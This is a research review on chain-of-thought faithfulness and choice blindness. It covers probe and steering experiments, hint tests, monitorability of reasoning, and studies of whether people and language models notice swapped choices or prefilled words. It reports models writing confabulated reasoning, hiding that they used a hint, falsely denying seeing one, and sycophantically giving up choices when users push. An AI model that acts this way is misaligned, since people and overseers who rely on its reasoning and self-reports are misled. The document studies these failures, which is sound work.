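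| Task | AUC of the probe | Answers that changed with an ellipsis | Answers that changed with wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

A probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers next tried steering. While the model wrote its response, they added a multiple of w to its activations to push it away from its original, correct answer. This changed the answer in more than half of cases. As a control, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w, which changed fewer answers. The random pushes still changed quite a few, because a badly disrupted model may start guessing, and a guess between two options is wrong half the time. The difference between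 w and the random directions was clearest in the larger models.

For cases where steering had produced a wrong answer, the researchers then had GPT-5-mini judge whether any premise in the reasoning was false and whether the conclusion followed from the premises. In *confabulation*, which has a narrower meaning here than in psychology, the conclusion follows but a premise is false. For example, when they steered a Qwen model towards approving of "telling on people", it wrote that this is another name for whistleblowing and therefore commendable. In *non-entailment*, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. One Gemma model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

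Cox and colleagues emphasise confabulation and non-entailment, but responses with both faults were more common than responses with either one alone. In a random sample of 200 responses, GPT-5-mini classified 47 as confabulation only, 40 as non-entailment only and 108 as both. Stronger steering produced more responses with both faults, so many of them may have come from a model that could no longer reason properly.

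### Can the reasoning still change an answer that a probe can read?

A high AUC can come from strong leanings instead of settled answers. If half the questions led to yes in 90% of runs and the other half in only 10%, a probe that could only distinguish the two halves would have an AUC of 0.81 + ½ × 0.18 = 0.9, where the second term covers pairs with tied scores. Yet the answer to every question could still be yes or no, depending on what the model happened to write.

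This can't explain the results on anachronisms. In the same example, an AUC of 0.988 would require the model to give its usual answer in 98.8% of runs, so the answer would be nearly settled. But wrong reasoning changed between 52% and 78% of the answers on this task. The models seem to have had a default answer that they kept when the reasoning was missing but often gave up when the reasoning contradicted it. Cox and colleagues conclude that answers were generally robust to changes in the reasoning, which fits the results with ellipses much better than the results with wrong reasoning.

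On logical deduction, the probe was much less accurate, but replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis still changed at most 20% of the answers. Perhaps the models could work out many of these answers in one step when they had to, but hadn't yet done so at the colon. The question alone would then determine the answer, even though a probe couldn't find it at that point. However, the researchers tested only correct responses and left worked examples with reasoning in the prompt, which may have made the answers look more stable.

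The steering results are also difficult to interpret, because the researchers steered the model at every token it wrote, including the final answer. Steering may have changed some answers indirectly, by changing the reasoning that led to them. In the whistleblowing example, it may have led the model to write a false premise, which then led it to the wrong answer. Cox and colleagues reply that this can't explain non-entailment, where the reasoning still supports the original answer but the model gives a different one. They are probably right, but steering could have changed those answers directly as the model wrote them. To test whether the state at the colon determines the answer, an experimenter could steer only at the colon and then let the model reason normally.

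The results differed for GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI trained to reason at length. Probes were considerably less accurate on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no more effect than the random directions, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models depend more on the text they write. It is also possible that this method of steering doesn't work well on them.

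### Tracking the answer during the reasoning

Boppana and colleagues tracked how the answer developed in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used three readouts at successive points in each chain:

- An attention probe predicted the final answer from the model's activations. It combined the activations for all the reasoning so far and learned which tokens to give more weight. Simpler probes that read one token at a time performed close to chance.
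- For a forced early answer, the researchers cut off the reasoning and made the model choose an option immediately.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and either named the answer that the model had indicated or replied that it couldn't tell.

If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can, the model may have reached an answer that its reasoning doesn't yet reveal. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. They found a lot of it on MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall. The probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, and the monitor's accuracy caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, all three readouts started near chance and improved at similar rates.

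The researchers measured this with a performativity rate, which is the average difference between how quickly the monitor's accuracy and the probe's accuracy improve. If the monitor's accuracy rises by 50 percentage points during some part of the reasoning while the probe's rises by 10, the text is mainly revealing an answer that was already there. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The difference between the two benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, with rates of 0.435 and 0.227.

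A rate of 0.417 does not mean that 41.7% of the reasoning was for show. The measure is also unaffected by a constant gap, so a probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would give a rate of zero.

"Performative" may also be too strong a word. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe was more than 90% confident in one option from the first step. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. But a student who is fairly sure of an answer might also go through the alternatives to check it.

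Checking can matter even when the probe is confident. Another question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38, the reasoning turned to the differences between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Someone who stopped the model just before that would have concluded that its answer was settled.

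Boppana and colleagues also examined points where the model seemed to change its mind by backtracking, reconsidering or suddenly realising something. If these were only for show, they should be just as common when the model was already confident. In DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU-Redux, they made up 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, and 4.5% in the others. According to the paper's abstract, they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in confidence, but these rates differ only about twofold.

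The timing was inconsistent too. DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations on MMLU-Redux tended to follow shifts in the probe's prediction, while GPT-OSS's changes of mind tended to come before them. The results also depended on how the researchers defined a shift. Backtracking therefore seems to be some evidence that a model is uncertain, but the answer didn't necessarily change where "wait" appears in the text.

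### Working backwards from a hint

None of these experiments shows how an early answer affects the steps that come after it. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced some of the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes two of their examples. In one, the model had to multiply a cosine by five, and the prompt included a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation in which the cosine came to 0.8. The researchers found that it had worked backwards from the hint, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, instead of calculating the cosine.

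This is what the justifying hypothesis predicts, but it is only one example, and the prompt supplied the answer. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, so we can't use it to determine how often models do this.

In the other example, the model added 36 and 59. Some parts of the network estimated the sum by adding roughly 36 and roughly 60, while other parts calculated it more exactly. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. This is evidence that models can misdescribe their own computations. But the model gave this explanation after it answered, so the example doesn't show that reasoning written before an answer is just as inaccurate.

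### Similar reasoning for opposite answers

If reasoning produces a model's answer, different answers should usually come from different reasoning. Jeripity Venkata tested this by giving eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, documents that contradicted what they had probably learned in training. The same model sometimes accepted a document's claim and sometimes rejected it, depending on the instructions.

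In 71 pairs of responses, a model gave opposite answers to the same question. The reasoning in these pairs was almost as similar (0.784 on average) as when the answer stayed the same (0.817), and much more similar than reasoning about unrelated questions (0.140). A score of 1 would mean that a language model represents the two texts identically. For example, one document said that Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese amateur astronomer, was a politician. Claude mentioned his astronomy, the comet he co-discovered and his guitar teaching in both responses, but it went along with the document in one and rejected it in the other.

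Jeripity Venkata concludes that most of the reasoning presents information the model has about the subject and does little to explain its decision. That may be true, but the method exaggerates how similar the texts are. Before comparing them, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which a model would use to explain why it chose one source over the other. Two texts about the same astronomer will also have a lot in common whatever they conclude.

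GPT-4o was an exception even by this measure, because its reasoning changed noticeably when its answer did. In models with private reasoning, the private reasoning differed more between opposite answers than the explanation in the reply did, though Gemini accounted for most of this difference. There were only three to 13 pairs per model.

### Can reasoning matter if it doesn't mention the hint?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that researchers have read too much into hint tests. A short text can't mention everything that influenced an answer, so it may leave out a hint and still describe the rest of the reasoning correctly. They ran the standard test on three small models and found that, when a hint changed the answer, the reasoning didn't mention the hint in at least 80% of cases. They then tested whether this reasoning had affected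 the answer anyway.

To do this, they used causal mediation analysis, which separates a hint's direct effect from its effect through the reasoning. Suppose a model gives option C a probability of 10% after reading a question and reasoning it wrote without a hint. If the experimenter adds a hint for C but keeps that reasoning, the probability rises to 40%, so the direct effect is 30 percentage points. The experimenter then removes the hint and swaps in reasoning that the model wrote when it could see the hint. If the probability is now 35%, the indirect effect is 25 points, which must have come through the reasoning text.

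When the hint was that a Stanford professor favoured an option, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect when the prompt contained the answer in a metadata tag, but generally smaller when black squares marked the suggested option.

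These results are good evidence that the reasoning did more than justify an answer the hint had already fixed, but they don't show that the reasoning was faithful. The professor's influence can pass through the chain of reasoning even when it isn't mentioned there. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also describes earlier findings that some reasoning models followed a hint and falsely claimed not to see one, rather than just leaving it out.

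Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument is less convincing. They sampled many chains for each question and calculated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. For one model, Gemma 3 4B, this reached almost 90% with 16 chains when the hint came from a professor. They take this to mean that a single chain often omits the hint for lack of space. But if each chain has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 mentions it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 89%. A reader normally sees only one chain, which at that rate would omit the hint 87% of the time.

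They point out that the rate hardly rose for the metadata and black-square hints, which they think rules out models mentioning hints at random. It could also mean that models mention those hints very rarely. With a 0.5% chance per chain, the rate after 16 chains would be only 8%. The language model they used to detect mentions was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it detected only 31% of the real ones. They repeated two of their other tests on reasoning with no hint words and reached the same conclusions.

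*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests why a model might use a hint without mentioning it. Training rewards a model for correct answers, so it learns to write things that help it reach them. For example, when it converts a number from hexadecimal to decimal, it can use the written result in later steps, but acknowledging the hint doesn't produce anything it can use.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asks in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) whether a model's reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor the model, even if the reasoning omits some influences on the answer. METR suggests treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad that the model uses for difficult tasks, rather than as a description of how it reached its answer.

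METR tested this view by giving models questions that they could answer only with a clue. Its *June–August 2025 progress report* states that when a model needed a chain of thought to use the clue, its reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that it was using one. A model can copy "the answer is C" without writing anything down, but it may need several written steps to work out a complicated clue, and those steps show that it is using the clue.

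*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* accepts that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but argues that any notable amount is still dangerous. How serious this objection is depends on how someone uses the reasoning. METR's result is reassuring for a developer who wants to catch a model carrying out a complicated plan. It is less useful to a job applicant who wants to know why a model rejected her, since a bias against her name might affect the decision without needing any written steps.

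### Recall, deduction and moral judgment

For questions that mainly require recall, the evidence suggests that a model often has an answer before it starts to reason, but this doesn't make its reasoning especially untrustworthy. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models with a strong initial belief mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning, but that unfaithful reasoning was more common when the initial belief was weak.

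Answers to harder questions seem to depend more on the reasoning, but not necessarily on all of it. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 80% confident, the model kept 97% of its performance on GPQA-Diamond and used half as many tokens. When they stopped it at 95% confidence on MMLU-Redux, it also kept 97% of its performance and used 68% fewer tokens.

How hard a question is also depends on the model. In the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance on MMLU-Redux and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. In the full model, with 671 billion, it was accurate almost immediately. The most capable models of 2026 may therefore have immediate answers to many questions that older models had to work out. But if Cox and colleagues are right about GPT-OSS 20B, training a model to reason could make it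 depend more on what it writes. Outside researchers usually can't inspect the activations of the leading commercial models, so they rely mostly on text-based tests such as planted hints.

We know less about questions of value. In Cox and colleagues' experiments, judgments of social acceptability were the most stable, since the probe predicted them almost perfectly and wrong reasoning changed only 10% to 38% of them. But the examples included actions such as "keeping things clean", which hardly anyone would object to. A model may not have an answer ready when its values conflict, and its choices sometimes shift when researchers turn reasoning on. To test this, researchers would need to probe the model at the last token before it reasons about real dilemmas, then sample many chains of reasoning on each one to see whether they all reach the predicted answer.

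## Do people and models notice when their choice is swapped?

Someone with a settled answer should object when given the opposite one. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested this by showing people pairs of photographs of women and asking which face was more attractive. They sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had just rejected. Most people took it without comment and gave reasons for choosing it. The researchers called this choice blindness.

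### The card trick

*Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?* (Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett, 2019) describes an experiment in which 120 participants chose between two faces in each of 15 pairs, and the experimenter swapped the photographs in three of the pairs. Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and others had as long as they wanted. The two faces looked alike in some pairs but not in others.

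Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. They noticed more with unlimited time, but still no more than 27% of swaps between dissimilar faces. Overall, similarity made no detectable difference, which is odd if people were comparing the photograph they were handed with their memory of the one they chose. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 70% of the swaps remained undetected after the experiment had ended.

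Some participants explained their choice by mentioning features that only the photograph they had rejected had. If a participant says he chose a woman for her dark hair, but the woman he originally chose was blonde, dark hair can't have been his reason. This is stronger evidence of confabulation than the stockings experiment, in which some shoppers could have been right about their reasons.

Other participants mentioned features that only the original face had. They were apparently remembering their real reason while looking at the wrong photograph, so a person can miss a swap without inventing a reason.

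Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, compared what people said about swapped and unswapped faces. They found no significant differences in uncertainty, specificity, emotionality, complexity or signs of deceit. People may talk the same way whether their reasons are true or false. If so, we can't tell from this comparison how often they make up the reasons for their ordinary choices.

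### Jams, moral principles and votes

Most people don't care much about a stranger's face, so the researchers tested other kinds of choice. *Choice Blindness* (2006), Johansson's doctoral thesis, describes an experiment in a supermarket. Shoppers sampled two varieties of jam and two of tea, and chose a favourite from each pair. The researchers then secretly switched the contents of the containers before shoppers sampled their supposed favourite again and explained their choice. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. Lars Hall and colleagues published a similar study in 2010, and Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett report that most people missed the switch even between flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit.

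In a study published in 2012, Hall and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with moral statements on a nine-point scale, shortly before a Swedish general election. The researchers then reversed two of the statements but left the ratings alone. For example, someone who had agreed that society should put citizens' welfare above their personal integrity would find the same rating next to the claim that integrity comes first. An experimenter read out the reversed position, checked that the person agreed with it, and asked why.

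Participants immediately spotted about a third of the reversals when the statements concerned general moral principles, and afterwards claimed to have noticed another 8%. They spotted nearly half when the statements concerned current issues. Even so, 69% of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals. They also missed 31.3% of the reversals of statements they had rated 1 or 9, the most extreme ratings. Those who noticed a problem tended to assume that they had misread the statement the first time.

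People who described themselves as politically active noticed more of the reversals on current issues, but a 2018 study with political questions didn't find this difference. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general didn't notice more reversals than other people.

A swap can also affect what people do later. In 2013, Hall's group reported that reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. In 2014, Johansson and colleagues reported that people who had accepted a swapped face tended to prefer that face when they chose again. In the poster experiment, by contrast, the preferences that women formed while writing reasons seem to have faded within weeks. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett discuss a similar contrast involving people's views of their romantic relationships. They suggest that giving reasons fixes a preference only when the person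 had none before, as is plausibly the case with strangers' faces.

### Did people really not notice?

People may notice a swap without reporting it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence for this from participants' pupils and behaviour. If the finding holds, some of the 87% of swaps that participants failed to report still registered with them in some way.

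How researchers question people also greatly affects how many swaps they notice. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2013 study by Petitmengin and colleagues in which people detected 33% of swaps under the usual procedure, but 80% when an interviewer first questioned them in detail about how they had chosen. This fits Ericsson and Simon's view that people report their thoughts more accurately when the researcher directs them to something they can remember. It also suggests that people still remembered much of the information when they accepted the wrong face.

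Marchant and colleagues thought participants might be trusting the experimenter over their own memory. Imagine a woman who feels that the photograph in her hand is not the one she chose. She would have this feeling in 80% of real swaps, but also in 10% of ordinary trials, because her memory of a face she saw briefly is poor. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that the experimenter gave her the wrong photograph, the feeling should raise that only to

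0.01 × 0.8 / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 7%.

She could reasonably conclude that she had misremembered. If she had initially thought a mix-up was 20% likely, the same feeling would raise that to 67%, and she would probably speak up.

To test the idea, Marchant and colleagues had 77 students choose between faces on a computer. Each time, the students explained their choice by clicking a button such as "Eyes" or "Mouth", and one button always read "I chose the other card". For two of the three groups, a fake Windows error interrupted the experiment halfway through, and an actor playing the experimenter came to fix it. He seemed confident and capable with one group, but admitted to the other that he didn't really know how to deal with such errors.

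| Group | Noticed the swap before the error | Noticed the first swap after it | Noticed the last swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent experimenter | 15% | 11% | 15% |
| Incompetent experimenter | 11% | 44% | 30% |
| No interruption | 13% | 13% | 29% |

Both groups with the actor had the same interruption, so the interruption alone can't explain the rise to 44%. By the last swap, the groups no longer differed significantly. Each group had only about 25 students, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but two other experiments that changed people's expectations before they started also supported the idea. The students may have become more suspicious of what they saw or merely more willing to complain, and we can't tell which from their button presses.

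An explicit warning doesn't always have the same effect. In a 2018 study of eyewitnesses, cited by Marchant and colleagues, telling people that errors might occur did not significantly change how many swaps they detected. Johansson and colleagues conceded in 2005 that most people would catch the swaps if they knew to look for them.

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject an outcome they wanted. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently did this when they had reached the outcome through a wrong action, and that this changed their later preferences. People therefore seem to check an outcome partly against what they remember doing, not only against what they wanted.

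### A mistaken memory or a new choice

Someone who accepts the wrong face may still prefer the first one and be wrong about which she chose. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett call this *choice error*. In *choice change*, she now prefers the second face and correctly says so, but doesn't realise she preferred the first a moment ago. In one of their examples, Helena picks a blue dress because it is brighter, but the shop assistant packs the grey one. At home, Helena tells her flatmate she chose the grey dress because it was more elegant. She may be wrong about what she prefers, or she may have come to prefer the grey dress when she found it in the bag.

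Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett think choice change is the better explanation in at least some cases. They argue that we should generally believe people who sincerely state a preference and defend it, and that an earlier, different choice isn't enough reason to doubt them. They also note that people later choose the swapped face, as they would if they had come to prefer it.

The later choices are weaker evidence that a person's preference changed than they seem. If she wrongly remembers choosing a face, she has a reason to pick it again, because she assumes she liked it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by revealing the swap and letting her choose again. She should return to her original choice if she had only misremembered, but often keep the swapped-in face if her preference had changed.

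Even if choice change is right, the explanations can still be false. "I chose her because she smiled" is a claim about the past, so it is false if the woman originally chosen wasn't smiling. The speaker may really like the smile now. If so, in the terms used for chains of thought, the speaker has constructed a new preference and then given a false account of how it arose.

### Swapping the choices of people who rate chatbots

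*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the card trick to the kind of human ratings that developers use in RLHF. Fifty people recruited online read 20 short exchanges each and chose the better of two chatbot replies. For ten of these, a second page showed the reply they had chosen and asked them to justify it. In four cases, the page instead showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading that labelled it as their choice. Participants couldn't see the other reply or the letter they had clicked, and couldn't paste text into the answer box.

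Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Eleven people made all 18 objections. Another nine never objected but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, although being asked about the study may have helped them work out what had happened.

Wu also classified what each explanation referred to, using language models as raters and then checking their work by hand.

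| What the participant wrote | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the reply they had chosen | 18 | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fit only the reply they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped reply | 42 | 21.0% |
| Gave vague praise that could fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

In one of the 42 cases, a participant read two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that discussed the planet Venus. The participant then saw the other explanation in its place. It wrongly stated that Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon, but the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

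These cases are the clearest confabulations, and they make up about a fifth of the swaps, far less than 91%. Wu interprets the 69 explanations that fit the original reply as a sign of implicit memory. More simply, these participants may have already known what they wanted to write and typed it without rereading the page. They would have missed the swap through inattention, but their reasons could still be true.

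Many of the participants may also have had only weak preferences. They agreed with the dataset's existing ratings just 56.1% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Other studies have found that people who are more confident in a choice are better at noticing a swap, so it is less surprising that participants missed many swaps if the replies seemed about equally good to them.

Real rating platforms don't secretly swap people's choices, so 91% isn't an error rate for RLHF data. To test the effect of wrong labels, Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in the data used to train reward models, which learn to score replies as human raters would. Reversing 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies fell by half when Wu reversed about 16% of the labels for a small model, or 33% for a larger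 one. A developer who looked only at accuracy could therefore miss substantial damage from wrong labels.

### Telling a model that it chose the other reply

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people as raters, so Wu tried a similar test on fifteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model compared up to 200 pairs of replies, stating and explaining its choice each time. The next message congratulated the model on choosing the reply it had actually rejected, and asked what made that reply stronger. The message was calmly worded and put no pressure on the model, whose original answer stayed in the conversation.

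Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. DeepSeek-V3 did so once in a pilot study of 100 pairs. It had called reply A "unhelpful and repetitive" and chosen B. When the experimenter thanked it for preferring A, it wrote that A was "focused, clear, and relevant" and that B was the one with the confusing tangent.

In another condition, the user correctly stated which reply the model had chosen, but said the other was much better and asked it to reconsider. The median acceptance rate was 91.4%. This figure covers only thirteen models because, for the other two, a coding error added a false claim about which reply they had chosen.

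The two results are compatible, because a model can know what it chose and still change its mind. The second condition tests sycophancy and doesn't require the model to detect anything. Some of the changes may have been reasonable, since the replies were often close in quality and a user's opinion is evidence about which reply is more useful to that user. But a rate above 90% means that most of these models gave up their choice almost whenever someone asked, even though they could read the arguments they had written for it.

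Wu then had the models give only the letter of their choice at the start, with no explanation. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false claim rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but only four of the fifteen models showed a statistically significant rise. One model showed the opposite pattern, and six detected nearly every false claim with or without an explanation. The abstract's wording, that removing the reasoning makes blindness "surge from near-zero to over 50%", therefore sounds more general than the results are.

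Wu concludes that some models detect the error by "shallow text matching" instead of monitoring themselves. This doesn't quite explain DeepSeek-R1's behaviour, because the letter was still there, and comparing two letters is the simplest kind of text matching. The model's own explanation of its choice may make the false claim harder to accept, because a model that has just called A repetitive would have to contradict itself to praise A. If it has only answered "B", it can argue for A without contradicting any earlier argument, and it might treat the claim as a mix-up of the letters or a request to hear the case for A.

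Models were also more likely to accept the false claim when their first preference was weak, according to Wu. But Wu counted a preference as strong if it matched the choice of the dataset's human raters and weak if it didn't. This doesn't measure how strongly the model favoured a reply, because a model could be very sure of a choice that the raters disagreed with. Resampling the first choice many times would be a better measure.

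The comparison with the card trick is loose, because Johansson's participants could only remember their choice, while Wu's models could reread theirs in the conversation. If a person holding a signed form that read "I choose B" agreed that she had chosen A, we would suspect politeness or carelessness before we suspected that she didn't know her own preference. A model that corrects the user shows that it has read the conversation, and anyone with the transcript could make the same correction.

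Deleting the first answer wouldn't solve this. The model's weights don't change during a conversation, so its only record of its choice is the text and the activations computed from that text. Without them, it would have nothing to compare with the user's claim and could only judge the two replies again. A closer equivalent of the card trick would keep the record but change the choice it shows.

### Changing the words in the model's own answer

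In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), software replaces every "the" with an unrelated word while a model answers a simple question, and the model has to continue from the altered text. When "doormat" was inserted into Qwen2.5-14B's answer about the number of letters in the English alphabet, the model noticed that the word was odd but attributed it to a typing error by the user. Qwen2.5-72B, whose answer about the days of the week now contained "rowboat", apologised and claimed that it had meant to write "That's all!"

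Both models detected the anomaly but gave a false account of its source, like the people in the moral survey who decided they must have misread the statement. A model has even less basis for inferring interference, because the text in its own turn is normally text it generated.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran and colleagues, 2025) found that models are biased towards an earlier answer when they believe they gave it themselves. To tell whether it wrote a particular word, a model could reread the conversation and judge whether the word fits. It could also consult what it had been about to write, if its activations still contain that information. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) investigated whether models use the second method.

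Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. Lindsey prefilled the model's answer with a random word, such as "bread" after a sentence that had nothing to do with food, and then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or said it by accident. Models usually replied, correctly, that they hadn't meant to say it.

Next, Lindsey tried to make it look as though the model had been thinking about bread all along. To find a direction in the model's activations that represents bread, Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then ran the conversation again with the same text, but added this direction to the activations at the original sentence, before the prefilled word.

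When the concept was planted, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes claimed that it had meant to say the word and gave a reason why the word had come to mind. It stated one invented reason confidently, but in the bread example it began to explain how the sentence had led it to bread, then dropped the explanation because the connection was so strange.

Lindsey repeated the test with 50 combinations of sentences and words. Opus 4.1 disowned the word significantly less often when the matching concept was planted, but only when it was planted in a range of layers slightly past the middle of the network. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, Anthropic's most capable models when Lindsey ran the experiments, showed the largest reductions, and many of the other Claude models showed smaller ones. Anthropic has since released several newer generations of models.

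Two comparisons make the result more convincing. Lindsey also planted the concept of an unrelated word, to check that the model wasn't just reacting to any disturbance. Planting "bread" after the prefilled word, when the model was asked whether it had meant that word, had no similar effect, which is what we would expect if the model checks what came before the word.

But the planted concept could have made the sentence itself seem to be about bread, rather than acting as a false memory of an intention. The model would then reread the conversation and judge that "bread" was a natural response. To make sure the planted concept hadn't overwritten the sentence, Lindsey tested whether the model could still copy it out. But a model might copy a sentence perfectly and still have a distorted sense of what it is about. The experiment therefore shows that the model's verdict depends on its earlier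 activations, but not exactly what those activations represent.

Discussions of these results often cite a figure of about 20% from the same paper, but it measures how often a model detects and names an injected thought, not how well it recognises prefilled words. Lindsey told the model that someone might inject a thought and asked whether it could detect one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 both detected the concept and named it correctly in about 20% of trials. Production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

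### Replacing what the model had planned to say

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked more directly for a stored intention, mostly in Llama 3.1 70B. They first gave the model eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". Across 50 attempts at each request, it wrote about only a small number of topics. Its base version, which hadn't had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, wrote about a much wider range. The request alone had largely determined which food the assistant would write about, even though there was no right answer.

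The researchers then told the model to answer the question and afterwards report whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. A model keeps a set of numbers for each token it processes, called keys and values, and uses them when writing later tokens. If the model stores its plan anywhere, the numbers for the user's request are a likely place. Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced these numbers with those from a more specific request, such as one to describe haggis, a technique known as patching. The visible text still let the model choose any food.

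The researchers used the patch in two ways. When the model had chosen its own topic, they changed its stored plan so that it didn't match what the model had written. When they had prefilled the answer with "Haggis is", they changed the stored plan so that it did match.

| What the model had written | Plan after the patch | Effect on its report |
|---|---|---|
| Its own answer, with no prefill | A different topic | Wrongly reported a prefill in all eight subject areas |
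| An answer with a prefilled opening | The same topic as the prefill | Probability of reporting a prefill fell from 0.56–0.99 to below 0.01 in four areas and 0.16 in the fifth |

The second test covered only the five areas in which a short prefill reliably made the model report one. In the first test, the researchers counted the patch as a success if it worked from any of several starting points. When they applied it from the first word of the answer, it worked in five of the eight areas. The effect is strong, but the evidence comes from a few simple prompts and a model that was well behind the best ones by 2026.

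The patch could still reverse the report when the researchers applied it only after the model had finished answering and was beginning to assess what it had written. The model apparently compared the answer with the stored plan when it had to report, rather than retrieving an earlier judgment about whether the text was its own. People may do something similar if, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, they work out an explanation only when someone asks for one.

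A model can also react to text it didn't write without saying so. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured this with entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each possible next token. Entropy is zero when the model is certain what comes next and about 0.69 when it is split evenly between two tokens. Five models each read their own and the other four models' answers to the same 20 prompts, and each had its lowest entropy on its own text. Prefilling a topic the model hadn't planned also raised entropy in the rest of the answer.

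This is a little like the pupil experiment, in which people seemed to register a swap that they didn't report. The researchers call it implicit recognition, which may be too strong, because a model could be more certain after its own text simply because that text is familiar. A model's certainty can also shift in response to someone else's words even though its verdict about who wrote them relies on other information. Applying only the part of the patch that corresponded to surprise and entropy didn't change the verdict on the prefill, while the rest of the patch reproduced the whole effect.

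A stored plan might also explain why the sentences that Macar and colleagues inserted into chains of thought had so little influence when the model hadn't written them. But Asvin G. and Lindsey studied the openings of answers and didn't test whether a model checks each step of a long chain in the same way.

### When the model's record of the request is wrong

In the experiments so far, the model still had something reliable to check against, such as its first answer or its earlier activations. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, changed the model's internal representation of what the user had asked for. The paper compares the result with the 2005 card trick.

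Ou changed the activations of six open reasoning models, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, so that they treated the topic of a user's request as a different one. In one of the eight pairs of topics, the user asked for a haiku about a cellphone and the model treated the topic as quarks, though the word "quark" appeared nowhere in the prompt. When Ou asked the models to quote the user's request, they named the planted topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic pair. In the four models whose poems Ou could score, 95 of 96 poems were also about the planted topic. The chains of thought discussed the wrong topic fluently and showed no sign of a problem.

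Adding a sentence to the prompt that stated the real topic made little difference. The models went back to writing only about the real topic in about 3% of cases, and they sometimes wrote about both. One model often explained the conflict in its reasoning by inventing something the user had done. When the real topic was quarks and the planted one was antibiotics, it wrote that the user had first asked for a haiku about a quark and then "corrected themselves". Across the different warnings, 29% of this model's chains contained such a story, and the rest asserted the planted topic without one. The two are hard to tell apart, and a human and a language model classified 21 of 24 chains the same way.

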